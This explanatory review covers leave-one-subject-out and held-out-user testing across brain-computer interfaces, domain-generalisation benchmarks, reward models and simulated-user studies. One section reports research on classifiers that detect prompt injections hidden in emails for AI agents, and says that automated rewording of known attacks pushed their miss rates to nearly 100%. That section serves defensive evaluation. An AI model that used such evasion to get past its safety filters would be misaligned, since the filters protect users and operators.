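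*Continual-Learning-Enhanced CNN–Transformer Framework for Real-Time Motor-Imagery BCI in Virtual Environments* (2026) reports four-class accuracy of 52.8% in offline cross-validation and 66.2% in the third live session, against a chance level of 25%. The offline score underestimated live accuracy by more than 13 points, but the two figures come from different decoders as well as different conditions, because the researchers had fine-tuned the network on the users' data in between.

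### Whether offline scores predicted live control

For the wristband, the offline and live group averages agree reasonably well. The gesture decoder was right more than 90% of the time on recordings from held-out people, and its first detection was right for 92 to 94% of live prompts. For handwriting, Kaifosh and Reardon warn against comparing the offline and live error rates directly, because live users could erase mistakes and the team calculated the two rates differently. The live and offline tests also used different people, so the results can't show whether a person with a good offline score would have good live control. The team tested only one decoder per task live, so the results also can't show whether the best offline decoder would work best live.

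*Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared four decoders live, using a simulated brain implant. Forty-eight newcomers wore a glove that measured their finger movements. A neural network turned these movements into artificial nerve-cell activity, which a decoder turned into cursor movements. Each person used one decoder over four visits. Three of the decoders could move the cursor at any speed in any direction, while the fourth chose among nine options: slow or fast in each of four directions, or stop.

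The restricted decoder let people hit an average of 93% of targets, compared with 56%, 39% and 26% for the others. It kept the cursor steadier but gave people less fine control of its speed. An offline test that scored decoders only on how closely they reproduced the intended speed could miss that advantage. The researchers calibrated each decoder to its user at every visit, so the experiment did not test transfer between people.

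An older study by Krauledat and colleagues gives offline tests some support. Its offline results carried over to live use when people controlled an interface with decoders built from their own earlier sessions, with negligible loss of performance compared with a new calibration. However, those users already had experience with the interface, and the study did not establish whether a decoder could transfer between people.

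None of the motor-imagery studies with newcomers compared each person's LOSO score with that person's later control of the same decoder, so it is still unknown whether LOSO predicts live control. A small study could easily miss a relationship. With 18 newcomers, the correlation between offline and live scores would have to exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The decoder would also have to stay fixed, at least in the first live session, so that changes to it could not hide the relationship.

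## Held-out-group benchmarks for AI classifiers

Researchers who build image and text classifiers use the same procedure as LOSO, but they usually hold out a "domain" instead of a person. A domain is a group of examples that share a source, such as one hospital, one camera or one author. Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out each domain in turn. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states the assumption behind averaging the results: the domains come from a "meta-distribution", and the goal is good expected performance over it. This is the same two-level model, with domains in place of subjects.

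| Brain-computer interfaces | Other AI classifiers |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | Domain, or group |
| Trial | Example |
| Decoder | Classifier |
| Population of people, Π | Meta-distribution over domains |
| Leave-one-subject-out | Leave-one-domain-out |

The same procedure can be applied unchanged to other AI classifiers, but the claim it supports depends on what counts as a domain, the group held out for testing. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets from real applications, including one of tissue images from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. A classifier trained to detect tumours in these images was right for 93.2% of new images from the hospitals it had trained on, but for only 70.3% from a different hospital. Because the 70.3% comes from a single hospital, it is limited evidence of how the classifier would perform at other new hospitals. *Set Valued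 Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the same source of images but treats each of the 43 patients as a domain. The training patients are chosen at random, so a test patient's hospital will usually be in the training data, and the results measure performance on new patients at known hospitals.

Accuracy can also drop on a new domain because its examples are harder for any classifier. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test examples fixed and changing only the training data. In one of their tasks, the classifier finds heads of wheat in photographs from countries absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 63.3% when they included some photographs from those countries in training, so unfamiliarity lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points.

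### Product reviews by unseen people

In another WILDS task, each domain is a reviewer. The classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, uses the text of an Amazon product review to predict its rating of one to five stars. Koh and colleagues trained it on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 others. They chose the settings using a separate group of reviewers, so no test reviewer influenced that choice. The table gives accuracy in percent.

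| Test reviews | Mean across reviewers | Reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New reviews by people in the training data | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| Reviews by unseen people | 71.9 | 53.8 |

The classifier was about three percentage points less accurate on average for people it had not been trained on. Accuracy varied much more from person to person, from 12% to 100%.

Koh and colleagues rank classifiers on this task by the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, the level that nine in ten reviewers reach or exceed, because the mean doesn't show how much accuracy varies between people. A mean of 71.9% could arise if everyone scored about 72%, or if 72% of people scored 100% and the rest scored zero. A company could promise a new customer a usable product only in the first case. The 10th percentile is 53.8%, so if new reviewers resemble those tested, about 90% of them will score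 at least that.

Some of the spread is luck, since 75 reviews measure one person's accuracy only roughly. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the classifier were equally accurate for everyone, chance would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. To estimate how much the noise lowers the real figure, suppose that scores follow a normal curve. The 10th percentile then lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the 18.1-point distance implies a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Chance over 75 reviews contributes about 5.2 of these, which leaves

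√(14.1² − 5.2²) ≈ 13.1 points

for real differences between people. Without the noise, the 10th percentile would be about 55%, so luck explains little of the gap.

Estimating a 10th percentile reliably takes many people. With 1,334 reviewers, about 133 fall below it, and its sampling error is roughly ±1.3 points. With nine subjects, it is little more than the worst score. The percentile also doesn't show how badly the classifier performs for the people below it, or why. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that don't reveal their rating, in which case no classifier could do well for them.

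When a developer can name the groups that matter, the worst group's score is more useful. For a WILDS task on detecting toxic comments, Koh and colleagues grouped comments by the identity they mention, such as Muslim or Black, and by whether they are toxic. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%. A training method that gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.0%. All of these groups appear in the training data, so the test measures unequal performance across known groups, not performance on a new one. With 1,334 reviewers, the worst score would be a poor summary because it depends on one person.

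WILDS doesn't show how often performance drops on new groups, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets in which performance dropped substantially. They left out a set of Yelp reviews, for example, where testing on different users caused no appreciable drop.

Later work on the Amazon task found that a little unlabelled data from the new person helps. The same words may go with four stars from one reviewer and five from another, a difference called concept shift. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave the classifier 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, alongside the review to be rated. Both the mean and the 10th percentile rose. The extra reviews are equivalent to unlabelled EEG trials from a new subject, so the gain wouldn't extend to someone writing their first review.

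### How the choice of validation data picks a winner

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test bench for seven image data sets. In one of them, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers compared plain training, which pools the training images regardless of domain, with eight methods meant to help on new domains. One of these, CORAL, pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every domain, much as Euclidean alignment does for EEG from different people.

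Each method has settings that the researcher must choose by scoring candidates on validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three sources for it:

- **Training domains:** some images from each training domain, kept out of training.
- **A held-out training domain:** each training domain in turn, as in nested cross-validation.
- **The test domain:** labelled images from the domain that supplies the final score. This is the same kind of leak as letting the test person decide when training stops, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

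The table gives average accuracy on the test domains, in percent, for four of the nine methods. MMD and IRM are two other methods that look for features shared across domains.

| Method | Validated on training domains | Validated on a held-out training domain | Validated on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
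| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL has the best average of the nine methods in the first column, and MMD has the best in the other two. IRM ranks eighth in the first column and second in the last. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain but tuned plain training on the training domains would report a gain of 2.2 points for IRM, even though IRM trails plain training by a point when both are tuned on the training domains.

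The winner changes only because of one artificial data set, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains. IRM scored 51.8% on it when validated on the training domains and 70.2% when validated on the test domain. Averaged over the other six data sets, CORAL comes first in all three columns, 0.3 to 0.8 points ahead of plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's main conclusion, that no method beat plain training by more than a point on average, holds either way.

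Validation on a held-out domain led to lower test scores than validation on the training domains, even though it seems the best match for a claim about new domains. Colored MNIST again accounts for most of the difference, but a shortage of domains probably contributes. PACS has four domains. After the researcher sets one aside for testing and another for validation, two remain for training, and the settings that work best with two may not suit the final classifier, which trains on three. Koh and colleagues had enough reviewers to avoid this problem.

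### Later findings on DomainBed

Researchers still report DomainBed scores. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), most of the gains that papers reported before DomainBed came from inconsistent test procedures rather than better methods. The size of a reported gain still depends on the baseline. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for plain training and 87.3% for the best method listed, a gain of 3.5 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with plain training in 2020, and using that baseline reduces the gain to 1.6 points.

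Pretraining has since made it doubtful that the test domains are new to the models, as it has for some EEG benchmarks. Many recent methods start from CLIP, a type of model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which may include images like those in the test domains. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided the images in five DomainBed data sets by how well the pretrained model already matched each image to its correct label. The best single method, CLIPood, scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the rest.

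Part of that gap arises because the less well-matched images are harder to classify. Even a model trained on the test domains scored 91.0% on the well-matched images and 75.8% on the others. But CLIPood fell 6 points short of that model on the first group and almost 19 on the second, so it generalised well mainly on images its pretraining had already prepared it for. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and are too easy for large pretrained models.

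### Detecting malicious prompts

Researchers have recently applied the same test in AI safety. Developers put classifiers in front of language models to flag malicious prompts, including instructions that attackers hide in emails or documents for AI agents to read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested such classifiers by leaving out one data set at a time. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but the main finding counts against the kind of classifier Fomin built.

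Fomin fed each prompt to an open language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to those activations to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The data came from 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related sets, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A classifier gives each prompt a score and flags those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious prompts but flags more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5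 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, whole data sets left out | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one 0.4% of the time under ordinary cross-validation, but 8.8% of the time on data sets left out of training. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on the left-out data sets.

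Pooling could exaggerate the gap. Most of the data sets contain only one class and have no AUC of their own, so Fomin combined the scores of 17 classifiers into one AUC. If one classifier's scores all run higher than another's, the combined AUC falls even if each ranks prompts well. Accuracy on single data sets doesn't depend on pooling, and it fell too. On ordinary emails from Enron, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none. Across the six data sets with an official test split, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

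### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from these sets correctly by recognising their source, just as a network in a diagnostic EEG study can give the correct diagnosis by recognising the patient. Using features that another network had extracted from the activations, a separate classifier identified the correct data set for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always choosing the largest set. Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations that the malicious-prompt classifier used.

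The eleven one-class data sets supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that relied only on this shortcut, identifying every prompt's source correctly and giving that source's most common label, would be right for about 90% of all prompts without detecting malice at all.

One-class data sets don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. On five of the six mixed data sets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the data set was held out of training. Fomin excluded the sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Similarly, in the seizure-detection result, a random split raised the score even though every patient supplied both labels.

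Fomin also tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data set. Average accuracy on left-out data sets fell by 1.75 points, though it rose by 21.4 points on one data set and fell by 34.4 on another. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. If the identifying directions carried only information about the source, deleting them should have helped, so some of that information also seems to help detect malicious prompts. Six other remedies, including reweighting the data sets, changed accuracy by at most a point. This agrees with the DomainBed result that methods designed for new domains rarely do much better than plain training.

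### Seventeen data sets chosen by hand

Fomin reports an AUC of 0.912, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 that treats the 105,000 prompts as independent. This is the same mistake as treating EEG trials as if each came from a different person. For a claim about new data sets, the sample size is 17. Accuracy on the left-out data sets averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points and a range from 42.8 to 99.6%. This gives an interval of about ±8.4 points for the average, before allowing for the training data that the 17 classifiers share.

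Even that interval assumes that the data sets are a random sample from some larger population. WILDS comes close to meeting this condition for reviewers, because Koh and colleagues selected them at random from people with at least 150 reviews. The 17 prompt data sets are ones that researchers happened to publish and Fomin happened to include, not a random sample of all the prompts that a deployed system might receive. The next source of prompts is therefore not exchangeable with them, and guarantees that rely on exchangeability don't apply.

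The data sets are also related to one another. Two of them contain direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left these out one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts, but when all data sets in that category were left out of training, it caught 44.6%. The first figure is a reasonable guide to how the classifier would perform on another data set of the same type, and the second to how it would perform on a type of request absent from its training. Fomin also found exact copies of harmless prompts in more than one data set, so some prompts in a left-out data set may still appear in training.

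In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study what a developer can guarantee without assuming random domains. In their model, each observed domain rules out the classifiers that make too many errors on it. If several classifiers remain, the data give no reason to prefer one over another on an unseen domain, so the developer can guarantee only to do about as well as the worst of them. If the observed domains are nearly identical, the remaining classifiers may include some that fail completely elsewhere, and the guarantee is worthless. By this reasoning, an eighteenth data set adds little if it resembles the first 17 and much more if it rules out a shortcut that works on all of them.

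### Attackers who respond to the classifier

A developer who deploys a classifier must also choose a threshold, which the AUC does not determine. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three published detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one data set. At those thresholds, the detectors' miss rates on other kinds of attack ranged from 1% to 97%. On the attacks they missed, their average estimated probability that the prompt was harmless was 99% or more.

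These tests used fixed collections of attacks, but real attackers can change theirs. Users of a brain-computer interface also respond to the decoder, but they are trying to make it work. An attacker whose prompt is blocked will keep rewording it until a version gets through. Biswas simulated a weak attacker with a program that reworded known attacks and had no access to the detectors' internals. The miss rate rose to nearly 100%.

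Fomin warns that a small gap between the two kinds of cross-validation does not guarantee safety, and also recommends adversarial testing. A poor score on a left-out data set is easier to interpret, because nobody wrote those prompts to defeat this particular classifier. A classifier that misses many of them is unlikely to do better against people who are trying to evade it.

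## Language models tested with unseen users

The developer of a chat assistant needs to know how well it will work for new users, but LOSO can't be applied to the whole assistant. The developer would have to retrain the large language model for each user left out, with that user's text removed from the training data. No developer could afford that much retraining, and nobody can list the people whose writing is in a data set collected from the web.

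### What a developer can refit

Some parts of an assistant are small enough to train repeatedly. One is the reward model, which scores possible answers. Developers use these scores to train the assistant. Another is a personalisation module, which adjusts answers to a particular user. A developer can cross-validate these parts, and small fine-tuned versions of the language model, by leaving out a different group of users each time.

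Testing the complete assistant requires a fixed-model test, in which the developer freezes the model, its instructions and its tools, then recruits people whose data wasn't used to tune any of them. This is statistically simpler than LOSO because everyone uses the same system, and the developer ships that system without retraining. But the result applies only to that version. If the developer uses the scores to improve the assistant, they must test the next version on new people, because the earlier participants' data is now development data.

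A person recruited for the test may have written a blog that the model was trained on. This doesn't bias the test if future users are equally likely to have done so. Leaked tasks are a bigger problem, because a model trained on the test problems will score too high with every user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose GPT-4o for their experiments partly because it came out a month before the benchmark they used.

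### Reward models on unseen people

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Researchers then measure how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a person preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

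Holding out a person requires knowing who made each rating or comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating from its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to an anonymous ID and a detailed profile. It includes census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. The Community Alignment dataset has 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026).

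Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared seen and unseen users. They used 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 from a set of Reddit summaries, and trained on half of the people in each of 20 random splits. They also divided each person's data in half, so even the "seen" scores come from choices the model had not trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over users.

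| Reward model | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model, not trained on these data | 60.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| One shared model for all users | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| VPL, personalised | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| LoRe, personalised | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Cai and colleagues' method, personalised | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

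"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than in LOSO, because the personalised methods received some labelled choices from each unseen user (about three conversations on PRISM and 50 pairs on Reddit). This amounts to a short calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses "unseen" in the same way. Only the first two rows show the results a complete newcomer would get.

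Cai and colleagues' method represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of two shared scoring functions. It learns starting weights that a single training step on a few examples should adapt to a new user. The method beat the shared model by one to two points.

The gap between seen and unseen users is close to zero in every row. This may be because the models had learned almost nothing about individuals, so their accuracy did not fall when the individual changed, rather than because they generalise well. Three conversations per person is little data compared with the hundreds of trials in an EEG recording. The low overall accuracy and the small gains from personalisation both fit this explanation.

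A second team got a similar result on PRISM. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others, with 64.0% accuracy.

Models lose some accuracy because they lack information about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models reached 70 to 75% without a user profile, while a judge that received each user's own criteria reached 98 to 99%. The near-perfect score is expected, because the same criteria determined the right answers. The gap of about 25 points shows how much accuracy is lost by judging on general quality instead of one person's requirements.

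The shared model also works better for some people than others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested models that predict how each individual will label a text. Accuracy was generally higher for people who tended to agree with others, but not significantly higher for people who had supplied more labels.

Accuracy for the worst-served people is harder to determine. A version of Cai and colleagues' method averaged 37.9% on the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. But each person supplied few test choices. PRISM has roughly 19 to 41 pairs per participant, depending on how researchers count them, so a test set of half those pairs would hold about 10 to 20. With so few pairs, even a model that was 65% accurate for everyone would average about 38 to 46% on the lowest tenth by chance. Chance could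 therefore explain most or nearly all of the low score, whereas it explained little of the spread among the Amazon reviewers, who had 75 test reviews each.

### What else stays constant when users change

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of users. Each pair of answers was in the training data 20 times and absent five times, along with everything else from the same person. For each pair they calculated

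memorisation = (average probability of the correct choice when trained on the pair) − (average probability when not)

This measures something different from the table above, because Cai and colleagues tested a model on new choices by people in its training data, while Verhoeven and colleagues looked at the choices the model had trained on. A reward model can therefore memorise many of a person's choices without becoming better at predicting their next one.

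The strongest predictor of memorisation on PRISM was which language model had written each answer. PRISM contains answers from 21 models, and the reward models had learned to favour the style of some of them. When a person rejected an answer from a favoured model, the reward model often predicted that choice incorrectly unless the choice was in its training data. Splitting by user doesn't expose this shortcut, because the held-out people rated answers from the same 21 models. A developer who wants to score answers from a new assistant should hold out language models as well as users.

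In Community Alignment, the reward models did notably worse on unseen choices by people with at most secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, but almost all of these people were recruited in a second wave meant to add less-educated participants. The effects of education and recruitment wave are therefore nearly impossible to separate, just as the effects of illness and hospital are when one hospital records all the patients. The worse results may not mean that less-educated users' preferences are harder to learn.

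Comparing countries raises similar difficulties. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reports a general reward model's accuracy on PRISM participants from seven countries other than Britain and the United States. Accuracy ranged from 51.6% for Mexico to 68.8% for Canada, and country-specific training raised the Mexican figure to at most 53.3%. The Mexican percentages are consistent with 366 test pairs, which would give a margin of error of about ±5 points if the pairs were independent. The true margin is wider because a small number of people supplied the pairs. The Mexican participants were also English-speaking crowdworkers, who may not be typical of people in Mexico.

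A developer with data from only one source can still make the test harder by holding out unusual users. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) grouped people with similar histories and chose test users for a personalisation module in two ways. One test drew users from every group in proportion, and the other held out whole groups that were small and isolated. The difference between the two scores gives some idea of how much worse the module performs for unusual people, though only for people as unusual as those already in the data.

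*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) tested a personalisation module using 40 people for training, 30 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test, with no overlap. As its title indicates, what the module learned from the training group did not carry over to new users.

New users also can't reveal a preference if the answers they choose from don't let them express it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, found that standard ways of collecting choices cannot teach a model certain preferences. For example, if every candidate answer is formal, nobody can show that they prefer an informal one, however many people are asked.

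### A randomised study of medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a live test with 1,298 adults in Britain, rather than scoring recorded choices offline. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

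The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from any person.

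For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model was right.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course of action, model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| At least one relevant condition, model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| At least one relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

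The participants' own answers were much worse. In every group that used a model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Accuracy in identifying conditions fell at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in about 69% when a participant described it. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants later supplied what was missing in only seven of those. The second drop came between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did hardly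 better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors who had read the referral letter and taken the patient's history made a diagnosis that matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question already contains the relevant history, so it doesn't test whether a model can obtain it. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the models.

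Random assignment makes the control group comparable to the group using the assistant, so the difference between their results estimates the assistant's benefit. A held-out score can't provide this estimate, because even if accuracy among new users is high, they might have done as well without the assistant.

The study's participants were only acting out common complaints, without real symptoms or fear. The study also used only ten scenarios, so its averages generalize better to new people than to new medical problems. It took place in late 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its percentages don't describe today's assistants. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. A more recent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, also cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found that the assistant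 advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of emergencies.

### Whether simulated patients predicted the result

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also did this, telling a model to act as the patient and consult one of the three assistants. They ran each combination of scenario and assistant ten times, for 300 conversations.

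The simulated patients did better than the real participants at both choosing the right action (57.3% of cases) and naming a relevant condition (60.7%). They also behaved too much alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right action or none did.

The simulation also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For the choice of action, scenarios with simulated accuracy ten points higher had real-user accuracy only two to three points higher. For conditions, simulated and real accuracy showed no relationship. These slopes are imprecise because each is based on only ten scenarios, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. The evidence that the simulation overestimated people's accuracy is stronger.

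### Simulated and real customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI agents that handle customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent changes orders or processes returns in a shop's database while a language model simulates the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database exactly right and tells the customer everything required.

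The first experiment kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulator and 75.9% with another. A nine-point difference between two agents could therefore come entirely from the choice of simulator.

They then recruited real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four of 18 tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five earlier runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five. The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50% by design.

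In the table, success is the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Calibration error is the average distance, in points, between real and simulated success rates at each difficulty level.

| Participants | Success | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
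| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

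Differences between countries were not significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. With forty people per country doing four tasks each, the margin of error is about ±8 points for one country and about ±11 for the difference between two. Recruitment also differed, because the researchers used an online platform everywhere except Nigeria, where participants recruited other participants.

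Across all American users, the success rate was 45.2%, which the simulation overestimated by only about five percentage points. The overall error was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Real users succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Part of the first discrepancy is probably regression to the mean. A task that fails five times in a row may have a true success rate of 10 or 20%, so new simulated runs would also have produced some successes. This doesn't explain the second discrepancy, since 60% is not an extreme score. With about 27 completed tasks at each level, chance would produce a calibration error of four or five points for a single group even if the simulation were exactly right. The six-point difference between India and young speakers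 of Standard American English is therefore weak evidence that the simulator suits one group better. The evidence is stronger for the two American dialect groups, which were larger.

The agent was also blamed for a larger share of failures with simulated customers than with real people. The researchers attributed 49% of failed conversations with simulated customers to the agent alone and 40% to the customer. With real people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend too much effort on the agent's errors and too little on helping it handle confused or incomplete requests.

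*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. A newer agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators were easier to serve than the people, who wrote shorter messages, gave less information at once and complained more. Stronger language models did not consistently simulate users more realistically.

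### What simulated users are good for

Simulation is cheap and repeatable, and it makes it possible to compare many assistants before any real person uses them. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, at a cost of about $10,000. It then compared people's ratings with ratings from simulated conversations, after averaging both within groups such as one assistant at one level of difficulty. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of the user raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. This simulated evaluation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

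These correlations are probably higher than they would be for new users. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a real person's conversation, and the profile included which mathematical concepts the person struggled with. The simulator already had information from the conversations it was meant to predict. The result shows that a simulator can imitate people researchers have already observed.

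*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for simulation. The researchers tested five AI interviewers on three topics in 15 studies with 450 people, and ran matching studies with simulated participants. Across 12 measures of interview quality, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86. They used surveys of the real participants to decide how many simulated people should be talkative, forgetful or reluctant to share, but a developer could collect this group-level information from a small pilot study.

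Simulated success rates can be inflated and still correlate highly with real ones. A simulator that added 14 points to every assistant's score would rank the assistants perfectly and have a correlation of 1 with real results, even though every score would be too high. Simulation can be useful for choosing between versions of an assistant even when it overstates how many new users will succeed.

If one language model plays all the simulated users, their behaviour reflects that model's tendencies, just as 10,000 trials from one person reflect that person's brain. Adding more simulated users reduces random noise but leaves the model's bias in place. Varied user profiles help only as far as the model acts on them.

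Prompting has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest errors by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a more human-like prompt that brought some behaviours closer to people's but reduced overall realism. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This is sensible, provided the developer uses the success rate measured with people.

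### A worked test design

A hypothetical company wants to know how often its assistant will complete an everyday task for a new customer. It recruits 200 new users in six countries and gives each of them 25 tasks.

| Choice | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out unit | The person, with all accounts and past conversations. Nobody takes part whose data helped train or tune the assistant |
| User history | None before the first task. After that, the assistant may use what the person has told it during the test, as the product would |
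| Recruitment | A random draw from people signing up in each country, about 33 per country, with age and dialect recorded |
| Tasks | A different random selection for each person from a large unpublished pool |
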